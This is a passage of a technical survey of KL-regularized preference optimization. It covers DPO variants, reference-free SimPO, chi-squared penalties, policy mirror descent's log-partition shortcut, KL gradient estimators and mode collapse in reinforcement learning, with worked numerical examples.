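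Moving references also help in DPO. TR-DPO, which Alexey Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed in 2024, updates the reference model during training. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, it raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 1.4 to 7.5 percentage points on four models. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites another comparison in which a moving reference beat a fixed one, this time with a variant called M-DPO.

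### Training without a reference model

SimPO, which Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen introduced in 2024, has no reference model. Its loss for one comparison is

−log σ((β / |y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ)

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a fixed margin. SimPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on all four models that Yuan and colleagues tested, by 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points.

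Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the core of this loss from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, building on a proof by Liu and colleagues. The steps are those for DPO, but α times the policy's entropy replaces the KL penalty, so the reward no longer contains the reference model:

r(x, y) = α log π(y | x) + α log Z(x)

Z(x) cancels as before, which leaves

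−log σ(α log π(y_w | x) − α log π(y_l | x))

The derivation does not supply the margin or the division by length, and Çağatan and Akgün describe both as practical additions. Dividing by length in fact disturbs the cancellation. If we interpret it as a temperature of α/|y| for each response, the reward becomes (α/|y|) × (log π(y | x) + log Z(x)). The difference between two rewards then contains

α log Z(x) × (1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|)

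which is zero only if the responses are equally long or Z(x) is one.

Some correction for length is still necessary. Removing the reference model is equivalent to using a uniform base measure over all strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each additional token multiplies the number of strings by 50,000, so long strings dominate the partition function unless the reward falls by about 10.8α per token. Liu and colleagues tested the loss on a Mistral model without length normalization or a margin. The model's responses were more than twice as long as after DPO, and its win rate was 12.8%, compared with 16.3% for DPO. A tuned DPO also beat ORPO, another method without a reference model, which had scored 14.7% in a comparable setting. Some of the reported advantages of reference-free methods over DPO may therefore come from a poorly chosen β for DPO.

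The margin partly replaces the reference model. In DPO the loss contains β(Δ − Δ_ref), so βΔ_ref acts as a margin that differs from pair to pair. Çağatan and Akgün found that Δ_ref stayed within a narrow range while they trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, and they suggest that a constant can therefore largely replace it. But they plotted batch averages, which hide the differences between pairs that HyPO is designed to address.

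### An entropy bonus in online training

SimPO learns from a fixed dataset. To test whether its objective also works when the policy generates its own responses, Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using a learned reward model. One set of runs subtracted the usual KL penalty from the reward, while the other used the same learning algorithm but added an entropy bonus, −(β/|y|) log π(y | x). They divided the bonus by response length because a policy can otherwise increase it by writing longer responses.

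| Model | KL penalty | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimized at 10⁻⁶, stable at 10⁻⁷ |
| Pythia 2.8B | Stable at 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimized at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Pythia 6.9B | Stable at 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimized at 10⁻⁶, stable at 10⁻⁷ |

Even the stable runs do not show that the bonus helps. On the smallest model, training at the lower learning rate did about as well with the bonus set to zero. The bonus shrank during stable runs and grew in those that overoptimized.

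The formulas suggest why. The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts away from the reference model, which pulls it back, while the entropy bonus grows as the policy drifts toward responses to which it gives low probability, which rewards the drift. Çağatan and Akgün also reversed the sign of the bonus, so that training penalized entropy. This prevented overoptimization in the 1B model at the higher learning rate, but no setting gave a stable improvement in the 2.8B model. Much tighter limits on each policy update did not give one either.

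Each configuration had only one random seed, so it is unclear whether the 2.8B model is really less stable than the smaller and larger ones. The experiments also cover only one task, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The contrast between the two penalties is more convincing because it appeared at all three sizes.

Training on a fixed dataset can still lead to overoptimization. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, SimPO overoptimized on Pythia 1B at every margin tested. It did well at 2 × 10⁻⁷, so a low learning rate can partly replace the reference model in limiting how far training moves the policy.

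### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL penalty can also fail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is named after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper models the learned reward as the true value of a response plus an error, and analyzes the case where the error is heavy-tailed. Such an error is occasionally enormous, because the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

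Suppose the reference model's rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³. A policy copies the reference model, except that it produces rewards above one million with probability 1 in 100,000. Those responses alone add at least 10 to the average reward. The KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats, because the policy so rarely departs from the reference model. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−t), the same policy would have a divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that under any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the extreme rewards are errors, the true value of the policy's responses hardly improves.

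The problem also appears in the partition function Z, which is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model. For a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite at every β, so no tilted distribution exists. An upper limit on the reward prevents this.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true value of the optimal policy without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it. They admit that independence probably fails in practice.

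To see which case applies, they sampled 16,000 texts from Llama 2 7B Chat and scored them with Starling 7B, an open reward model. The scores were approximately normal, hence light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a divergence of 13 nats. These tests measure the reward, so they give only indirect evidence about its error. Future reward models may also behave differently.

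### Chi-squared preference optimization

Audrey Huang and colleagues, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a stronger penalty. Let t be the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), and let C be its average over the policy's own responses. If a fitted reward has error e(y), the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

average of |e| under π ≤ √C × √(average of e² under π_ref)

If the reference model wrote the compared responses, training keeps the last factor small, and √C bounds how much larger the error can become under the policy. If the policy writes a response 1% of the time that the reference model writes one time in a million, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but C is about 101, so the error could be ten times as large. The chi-squared divergence, (C − 1)/2, measures this risk directly.

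Their method, χPO, penalizes both divergences. This replaces log t in DPO's loss with t + log t, and χPO also clips the difference between the two responses. If rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy can multiply a response's reference probability by at most about 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. Under a KL penalty alone, the factor can reach about exp(R/β). The one-in-a-million response now needs a reward lead of about 500,000β for even odds, instead of 13.8β under a KL penalty alone. With a lead of 1.38 at β = 0.1, its probability rises only to about 12 in a million.

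One of their examples shows the benefit of this caution. The reference model gives four responses probabilities of 0.50, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40. The first has a reward of 0.5, one of the two rare responses has a reward of 1, and the other two have a reward of 0. If neither rare response appears in the comparisons, the data cannot show which of them is good, and the fitted reward may be high for the wrong one. In that case, at β = 0.1, the DPO policy produces the wrong one 94% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference model. The χPO policy produces it 26% of the time and averages 0.36. A larger β helps DPO, which averages 0.33 at β = 0.5, but Huang and colleagues show that even at the best β, DPO's shortfall shrinks far more slowly than χPO's as the dataset grows.

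They also prove that χPO competes with any policy that the reference model covers well, even if the data contain little information about other policies. The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the network can represent the optimal policy. The error bound contains a factor of exp(2R), which exceeds 20,000 when rewards span a range of five. Çağatan and Akgün report that they could not reproduce the method's empirical results.

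## From 2025: partition functions and KL terms estimated from samples

The partition function Z(x) cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers scores each response separately, so Z(x) does not cancel. The term β log Z(x) is the reward above which a response should become more probable, and since 2025 several training methods have estimated it from a few responses. The KL penalty is also an average over responses, and some widely used software computes its gradient incorrectly.

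### Policy mirror descent

Policy mirror descent is a method that works in rounds and uses the current policy as the reference model for the next round. If π_t is the policy at the start of a round, the target π_{t+1} is the tilted distribution with π_t as the reference model, which means that

log(π_{t+1}(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) = r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

One can treat this equation as a regression problem. The team samples responses from π_t, scores them, and adjusts the policy to minimize the squared error between its log-ratio to π_t and the right-hand side.

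The more common policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, do not need Z. They change the parameters in proportion to the average of reward times ∇ log π(y | x) over the policy's own responses. The average of ∇ log π over those responses is zero because probabilities sum to one, so subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the average update.

This holds only if the responses come from the current policy. Large training runs generate responses in big batches or in parallel with training, so many responses come from a version of the policy several updates old. Policy-gradient methods correct for this by weighting each response by how much its probability has changed, and they clip extreme weights. The regression needs no such weights. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the regression's gradient is that of the penalized objective with the weight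 π/π_t removed. Without that weight, the constant log Z(x) affects the result.

### The mean-reward shortcut

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used this kind of regression to train its language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 in 2025. Its version replaces β log Z(x) with the mean reward of the sampled responses. In the three-response example, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mean reward is 0.7. β log Z is 1.03 at β = 1 and 1.84 at β = 0.1, so the shortcut is accurate only when β is large. Zhang gives the exact difference:

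β log Z(x) = (mean reward under π_t) + β KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1})

The shortcut leaves out the KL term, which, multiplied by β, is 0.33 at β = 1 and 1.14 at β = 0.1. To match every regression target, the policy's probabilities would have to sum to 1.39 at β = 1 and to about 88,000 at β = 0.1. Probabilities must sum to one, so the policy can only fit the targets approximately.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, worked out what the compromise is. Write ρ for the ratio π(y)/π_t(y) and r̄ for the mean reward. Minimizing the squared error, with a Lagrange multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, gives

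log ρ + (λ / β²) ρ = (r − r̄) / β

For the tilted distribution, the same number, log Z, comes off every log-ratio. Here the amount that comes off grows with ρ, so the responses that gain the most probability lose the most of their gain. The same policy maximizes

(average reward) − β KL(π ‖ π_t) − (λ / β) × (C − 1) / 2

where C is the average of π/π_t over the policy's own responses. The last factor is the chi-squared divergence that χPO uses as a penalty on purpose. The shortcut introduces it by accident.

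| β | Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tilted | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 1 | Mean-reward shortcut | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | Tilted | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | Mean-reward shortcut | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

When β falls from 1 to 0.1, the weight λ/β on the hidden penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.33, so this penalty still restrains the policy when the KL penalty has almost disappeared.

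The hidden penalty also depends on how hard the prompt is. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and π_t is correct with probability p. For small β, λ/β approaches p(1 − p). A policy that moved all its probability to correct answers would have C = 1/p, so its hidden penalty would be (1 − p)²/2, which is nearly 0.5 when correct answers are rare and nearly zero when they are common. At β = 0.05, one round of the shortcut would ideally raise a success rate of 10% to 90%, and a success rate of 1% to 38%. The tilted distribution would have a success rate of almost 100% in both cases.

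### Why the wrong constant can train better

The tilted distribution improves faster in theory, but one has to estimate its normalizing constant from few responses. Suppose a team draws 16 responses to a prompt on which the policy succeeds 1% of the time, again with β = 0.05, and estimates the constant for each response from the other 15. The correct log-ratio for a wrong answer is −15.4. If the other 15 are all wrong, which happens 86% of the time, the estimated target is zero. If one of them is correct, the target is −17.3. The target for the same wrong answer therefore depends almost entirely on whether the other samples happen to include a correct one. If the team uses the mean reward instead, the targets in these two cases are zero and −1.3.

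The shortcut does not remove every problem. If exactly one of the 16 answers is correct, both versions train the model to make that answer e²⁰ times as probable. But if correct answers make up 1% of the total and all gain equally, none can become more than 100 times as probable. Xu and colleagues find that the estimate of log Z becomes reliable only when the number of responses is on the order of 1/p.

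They trained two Qwen models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 32 attempts at each problem. The table gives the average accuracy. The on-policy gradient uses fresh responses for every update, while the other methods make 16 updates on each batch. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that weights whole responses instead of tokens.

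| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| GSPO | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| On-policy gradient | 18.5% | – |
| Mean-reward shortcut, best β | 19.6% | 44.0% |

Training with an estimate of log Z was highly unstable and could collapse even at a much larger β. On the smaller model, the shortcut scored between 17.6% and 19.6% at three values of β, so it did not clearly beat the on-policy gradient, but it was more than four times as fast per token. On the larger model, it matched GSPO.

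The proof applies to the exact minimum of the loss, which 16 updates per round may not reach. The experiments also divide each squared error by the length of the response. By the same derivation, this division multiplies the hidden penalty on a response by its length, so training would raise the probability of long solutions less.

### Other ways to handle the constant

One can also train a network to predict the constant. FlowRL, a method from 2025, learns log Z(x) together with the policy. Zhang describes a simpler option for answers that are either right or wrong, which is to predict the success rate p and calculate

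β log Z = β log(1 − p + p exp(1/β))

For other rewards, the network has to predict the average of exp(r/β). If it is trained to predict the reward itself, it learns the mean reward again. An error of ε in the constant shifts the gradient by ε times the average of ∇ log π over the training responses. That average is zero for fresh responses, so errors matter more as the responses get older.

A group of responses to the same prompt can remove the constant altogether. For each response, calculate

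h = r − β log(π / π_t)

Under the tilted distribution, h equals β log Z for every response. In the three-response example at β = 1, the log-ratios for A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, so h is 1.03 for all three. One can therefore minimize the variance of h within the group, using the group average in place of the unknown β log Z. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues subtracted a group average of this kind in 2025. Minimizing the variance is equivalent to comparing every pair in the group. The earlier method REBEL makes this comparison with two responses.

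At the start of a round, all the log-ratios are zero and the average of h is the mean reward, so the group method and the shortcut begin with the same gradient. The gradients diverge as the policy changes, because the group average includes the growing KL term. If the policy can represent the tilted distribution, that distribution is the optimum of the group method but not of the shortcut. The group method's loss still depends on which responses are in the group, and with a single response the variance is always zero, so training has no effect.

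Training on a single response per prompt is attractive for agents, because each task can take many minutes. Zhang therefore applies the regression to tokens. A token's advantage is the amount by which it raises the expected final reward if π_t writes the rest. Advantages average zero at every position, so the constant is just a KL divergence between two next-token distributions, which can be calculated by summing over the vocabulary. The final reward can replace the advantage without biasing the gradient if training subtracts the average of ∇ log π over the tokens that π_t might have written.

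The token version has a different target distribution because an advantage uses the average future reward, whereas the tilted distribution requires the soft value. For example, suppose π_t makes all four strings in the two-token language equally likely, and "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb" have total rewards of 1, 0, 2 and 0. At β = 1, the tilted distribution gives "ba" a probability of 0.61, and the token version gives it 0.55. Zhang's paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it is unclear how well the method trains a real model.

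### Sampling without training

A team can also sample from the tilted distribution when a user asks a question, without changing the model. If the team knows the highest possible reward, r_max, it can sample exactly using the filtering procedure from the Bayesian reading, which keeps each draw from the reference model with probability exp((r − r_max) / β). Getting one response takes exp(r_max / β) / Z draws on average, which is 2.6 in the three-response example at β = 1 and 5 at β = 0.1. If only one response in a million had the highest reward, a small β would require about a million draws.

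With a fixed budget, one can draw N responses and pick one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), as Deng and colleagues did with their residual models. Z cancels from these probabilities, but the result is only approximate. With N = 2 and β = 1, C is picked 30% of the time instead of 53%, because most pairs do not contain it. NCA learns the same probabilities from lists of two responses, since both methods normalize over the sampled list instead of over all text.

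### Differentiating an estimate

Policy-gradient methods avoid Z but still need the gradient of the KL penalty. Practitioners use three estimates of the divergence, known as K1, K2 and K3. For a response y that the policy has generated, let w = π_ref(y)/π(y). Then

K1 = −log w

K2 = (log w)² / 2

K3 = w − 1 − log w

The average of K1 over the policy's responses is, by definition, the reverse KL divergence. K3 has the same average because w averages one, and K3 usually varies less than K1. K2 has a slightly different average but is accurate when the two models are close.

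Programmers often add one of these estimates to the loss and let the software differentiate it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that this usually gives the wrong gradient. If k(y) is the estimate, the divergence is the sum of π(y) k(y) over all responses, and the product rule gives

∇KL = Σ π(y) ∇k(y) + Σ π(y) k(y) ∇log π(y)

Changing the policy also changes which responses it generates, and the second sum accounts for this. Automatic differentiation works on responses the policy has already generated, so it produces only the first sum.

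For K1, ∇k is ∇ log π, which averages zero. A loss with K1 therefore applies no penalty on average and only adds noise. For K3, ∇k is (1 − w) ∇ log π, and since π(y) × w = π_ref(y), its average is

−Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This is the gradient of the forward divergence, but the objective contains the reverse one. For K2, ∇k is log(π/π_ref) × ∇ log π, whose average is the correct gradient. Of the three, only K2 gives the right gradient when used in the loss, even though its own average does not equal the divergence.

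The alternative is to subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number, as InstructGPT did with K1. This produces only the second sum, which is the correct gradient for K1 because its first sum is zero. GRPO instead puts K3 in the loss.

The table applies these formulas to a policy that assigns probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 to A, B and C, with the usual reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It shows the derivative of the penalty with respect to each response's logit. Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its derivative.

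| Estimate and place | Average value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (correct) | 0.32 | −0.24 | −0.10 | 0.34 |
| K1 in the loss | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K2 in the loss | 0.34 | −0.24 | −0.10 | 0.34 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.32 | 0.08 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.32 | −0.32 | −0.01 | 0.33 |

K3 in the reward has the wrong sign for A. The policy already writes A much less often than the reference model does, so K3 is large for A, and subtracting it from the reward teaches the policy to write A even less.

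K3 in the loss does pull the policy toward the reference model, but it changes the optimum. For a single choice among several outputs, Tang and Munos give the best policy as

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y))

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. Reward no longer enters through an exponential. At β = 1, A, B and C get 0.21, 0.22 and 0.57, which is not far from the tilted distribution. At β = 0.1, A and B together keep about 5%, whereas the tilted distribution leaves them almost nothing.

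For text, even this description is only approximate. Programs usually compute K3 token by token on text sampled from the policy, and Tang and Munos point out that the resulting gradient is not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses. Token-by-token penalties also omit each token's effect on later tokens. The correct gradient for whole responses weights each token's ∇ log π by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end.

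### How much the errors matter

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. Using K3 in the loss gave about the same reward at a given KL divergence as using the correct per-token gradient. The policy stayed close to the reference model, where forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. Using K1 in the loss required the largest divergence for the same reward, as expected without a working penalty.

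The difference was large when they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing only the KL divergence. Training with K3 in the loss made little progress, while the correct per-token gradient reduced the divergence. The gradient for whole responses reduced it faster, especially with techniques that lower its variance.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared K1 and K3 in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics, using fresh responses for every update. K1 in the loss made some runs unstable, and K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. K1 in the reward, which is the correct version, and K3 in the loss were both stable. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than K3 in the loss, with the following relative gains:

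| Model | Mathematics tests | College science tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

These gains may come partly from a weaker constraint on the policy, not entirely from the correct gradient. A smaller β gave higher accuracy with both methods, so a weaker penalty helped in these tasks. At the same β, K1 and K3 may not keep the policy equally close to the reference model, and in a further analysis the forward KL stayed lower with K3. Comparing them at equal divergence would separate the two explanations. But the model also did better when Shah and colleagues put K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the missing sum, than when they put it in the loss alone.

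When the responses come from an earlier version of the policy, none of the four configurations gives an unbiased gradient. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles, using responses the policy had generated 5, 10 or 20 updates earlier. Training was unstable without a penalty, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilized it.

Zhang and Ba instead recommend putting a per-token penalty in the loss, with a corrected gradient. They argue that putting the penalty in the reward penalizes each token for the divergence of all later tokens, which does not help when a model writes long chains of reasoning and the reward is reliable. Their correction multiplies K3 by the ratio of the token's probability to a frozen copy of that probability. The ratio equals one, so the value of K3 does not change, but the ratio's derivative is ∇ log π, which supplies the missing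 sum for that token.

The two recommendations lead to different optima, because only the penalty on whole responses yields the tilted distribution. The experiments do not settle which works better. Shah and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens in their main tests and did not try a corrected per-token penalty. Zhang and Ba's largest gains come from combining their penalty with a moving reference model.

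## From 2025: targets that a trained model cannot reach

A single network may be unable to produce the tilted distribution, and since 2025 several papers have worked out the consequences. When it can't, DPO sometimes leaves the model worse than it was before training. The same limitation may help explain why reinforcement learning makes models' answers less varied.

### Easy to score, hard to write

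Every reward function has a matching set of logits, but a network of practical size may be unable to compute them. Lin, Jaech and colleagues proved this in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021). If each text is a logical formula followed by values for its variables, an energy-based model can quickly check whether the values make the formula true, and give the text zero probability if they don't. An autoregressive model has to finish the formula before it writes any values. To match the energy-based model, it must complete only formulas that some values make true, and nobody knows a fast way to decide whether an arbitrary formula has such values. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no autoregressive model can do so if its size and its computation per token grow only polynomially with the length of the text.

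Dymetman points out that a simple test of correctness can turn an ordinary language model into a distribution of this kind. For example, the reference model might write random formulas and values, with a reward of one if the values make the formula true and zero otherwise. Lin and colleagues' theorem is a worst-case result, so it gives no estimate of how far a network falls short on ordinary prompts.

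### How clean data can make DPO worse

What DPO finds in such cases is the subject of work by Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Suppose labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and compare responses y and y′ n(y, y′) times. With unlimited data, the DPO loss is, up to a constant,

Σ n(y, y′) × KL(true probability that y wins ‖ policy's probability that y wins)

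where the policy's probability comes from its implicit rewards. Minimizing this loss projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards that the policy can express, with the comparison counts as weights. If that set contains the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, every term can be zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise, the counts determine which pairs the policy fits well and which it fits badly.

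Their example has three responses, a₁, a₂ and a₃, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Both the starting policy and the reference model have θ = 0, which makes all three responses equally likely. Because a₁ and a₂ have higher rewards than a₃, both should become more likely than a₃, but every θ that raises one of them above a₃ pushes the other below it.

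Up to a constant, the implicit rewards of a₁, a₂ and a₃ are βθ, −βθ and 0. Labelers prefer a₁ to a₃ in 73% of comparisons between the two. If nearly all comparisons are of this pair, DPO fits that rate by setting βθ close to 1, which also makes a₂, the best response, less likely. At β = 1, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Policy | a₁ (reward 2) | a₂ (reward 3) | a₃ (reward 1) | Average reward |
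|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Tilted distribution (out of reach) | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 2.58 |
| Best reachable policy | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |
| DPO, equal counts | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, a₁ against a₃ 100 times as often as each other pair | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 1.85 |

In the last row, DPO has lowered the average reward even though the data are unlimited and include every pair, and the loss is at its minimum. Even with a less extreme imbalance, DPO moves in the wrong direction for any β once comparisons of a₁ with a₃ outnumber those of each of the other pairs by more than about 3.6 to one. Reinforcement learning on the correct reward would, at its optimum, find the best reachable policy, whose average reward cannot be lower than the reference model's.

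### Extra variables for the unreachable part

The remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, relies on an approximation for large β, when the policy stays close to the reference model. In that case, reinforcement learning finds the same policy for two rewards if their difference δ satisfies

average over the reference model's responses of δ(y) × ∇ log π_ref(y) = 0

In the example, this condition means that δ is the same for a₁ and a₂. The true reward (2, 3, 1) is therefore the sum of an implicit reward of (−½, ½, 0), which leads to the right policy, and a δ of (2½, 2½, 1), which does not affect the policy. DPO fails because it must fit the labels with the implicit reward alone. AuxDPO adds an adjustable δ to the implicit reward of each response in the data and penalizes violations of the condition. Together, the implicit reward and δ can fit the labels exactly, so the counts no longer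 matter.

The researchers trained three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro exam questions correctly before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it answered 39.3% correctly with AuxDPO, 31.7% with IPO and 27.1% with DPO. AuxDPO also ranked pairs of responses more accurately than DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. Its advantage was particularly large when only a small part of the network was trainable, as one would expect if the policy's limits cause the problem.

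However, the version for large models departs from the theory. When a model has billions of parameters, the gradients of the few responses in a batch are normally linearly independent, so the only δ that satisfies the condition exactly within the batch is zero. The implementation therefore uses a soft penalty and keeps δ from vanishing. A separate offset for every response might also help by absorbing label noise.

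### When the reward model is the weaker one

The usual pipeline is also limited, because its reward model may be unable to represent the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compares the two approaches on the true reward minus the KL penalty, assuming unlimited data and exact optimization.

| | Policy can represent the tilted distribution | Policy cannot |
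|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Equal | The pipeline is at least as good |
| Reward model cannot | DPO is at least as good | Either can be better |

The example with a₁, a₂ and a₃ belongs in the top right cell. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons of the current policy's responses, cannot always eliminate the gap there. In the bottom right cell, the pipeline and ordinary DPO perform equally well if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, and online DPO can then outperform both.

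Shi and colleagues expect a policy to be weaker than a reward model of the same size. The reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas the policy's logits must include the soft value of every unfinished one, which depends on the reference model as well as on the reward. For the same reason, DPO can need more data. In their two-token task, the reward of the first token depends on only k out of d features. A reward model fitted with a method that looks for few relevant features has a squared error on the order of k log d / n after n comparisons. DPO's error is on the order of d / n, because adding the soft value makes many more features relevant. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, DPO's error is about 14 times as large, ignoring constants.

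In tests on GPT-2 Large, a separate classifier supplied the true reward. Reinforcement learning on that reward beat online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen. Online DPO won when the policy was fully trainable and reinforcement learning had to use a weak reward model. These results agree with the table, but imperfect optimization can outweigh the differences the table describes. In the movie-review test by Rafailov and colleagues, DPO beat PPO even when PPO trained on the true reward. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's success in that paper to a weak reward model, but that cannot explain the runs in which PPO used the true reward.

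### From the filtered model to a single answer

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers often raises a model's accuracy on a single attempt, but sometimes leaves it less likely than the original model to succeed at least once in many attempts. For example, an original model that solves each problem 10% of the time will solve about 99.9% of the problems within 64 attempts, while a trained model that always solves 60% of them and never solves the rest will stay at 60%.

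If the reward is one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, all distributions over correct answers have the same average reward, including one that always gives the same answer. Among these, the KL penalty favors the distribution closest to the reference model, which is the filtered model, the reference model restricted to correct answers. The tilted distribution approaches the filtered model as β shrinks.

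Dymetman argues that a network that cannot represent the filtered model tends to end up somewhere else. For two policies π and π′, the objective for π′ exceeds that for π by

(success rate of π′ − success rate of π) − β × (KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref))

When β is small, a slight advantage in success rate outweighs a large difference in divergence. A network can easily memorize one correct answer and succeed nearly every time. Covering all the correct answers in the right proportions is much harder, and a network that only comes close also produces some wrong answers. The network that memorizes one answer therefore scores higher on the objective.

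Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of 0, 1 and 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens are the same, which is true of 9 of the 27 sequences. The reference model produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot use the first token when choosing the last. Because there are so few sequences, he could calculate the objective and its gradient exactly.

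| β | Entropy (nats) | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many others |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. The forward KL from it to the trained policy rises to about 6.3 nats, compared with 1.0 for the best policy of the same kind. But that policy is correct only 39% of the time, little better than the reference model.

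The policy's limits explain only part of this collapse. The last token depends only on the middle one, so the policy can be correct every time only if each middle token follows a single first token. It can then produce at most three sequences, as it nearly does at β = 0.2. But three sequences in the right proportions are just as correct as one and have a smaller KL penalty, so a single sequence is never the optimum. At lower β, gradient ascent must therefore have failed to reach the optimum. Dymetman found that a policy that could represent the filtered model also collapsed at small β. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

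### Is the target itself too narrow?

In the ICLR 2026 paper *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target distribution itself often lacks diversity. If two correct answers have the same reward and the reference model writes one of them 1,000 times as often as the other, the optimal policy will too. If their rewards differ by 0.1, the odds change by a factor of exp(0.1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01. At the lower β, even a network that matched the target perfectly would almost always produce the better answer. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards so that the target covers all the good answers. Their explanation is compatible with Dymetman's, because the filtered model keeps the reference model's diversity but cannot add to it.

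*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* traces the collapse to a feedback loop. If each final answer has its own logit, gradient ascent on the average reward changes the log-odds between answers i and j at the rate

pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

where p is an answer's probability and a its reward minus the average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04 and all others are wrong. Both have an a of 0.9, so the log-odds grow at a rate of 0.018 in favor of the more common answer, although it is no better. The drift slows as accuracy approaches 100%, because a approaches zero.

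With a KL penalty, the objective has a single maximum, where equally good answers keep the proportions they have under the reference model. The paper's claim that collapse is inevitable even with this penalty therefore does not follow. The feedback loop may still affect how training proceeds before it reaches that maximum.

The proposed correction divides each reward by the answer's frequency in the group of sampled responses, which leads to probabilities proportional to reward. The tests used HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid answers, and measured the share of valid answers that the trained model found.

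| Method | Causal graphs | 3D reconstruction | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL, which learns log Z(x) | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with the correction | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

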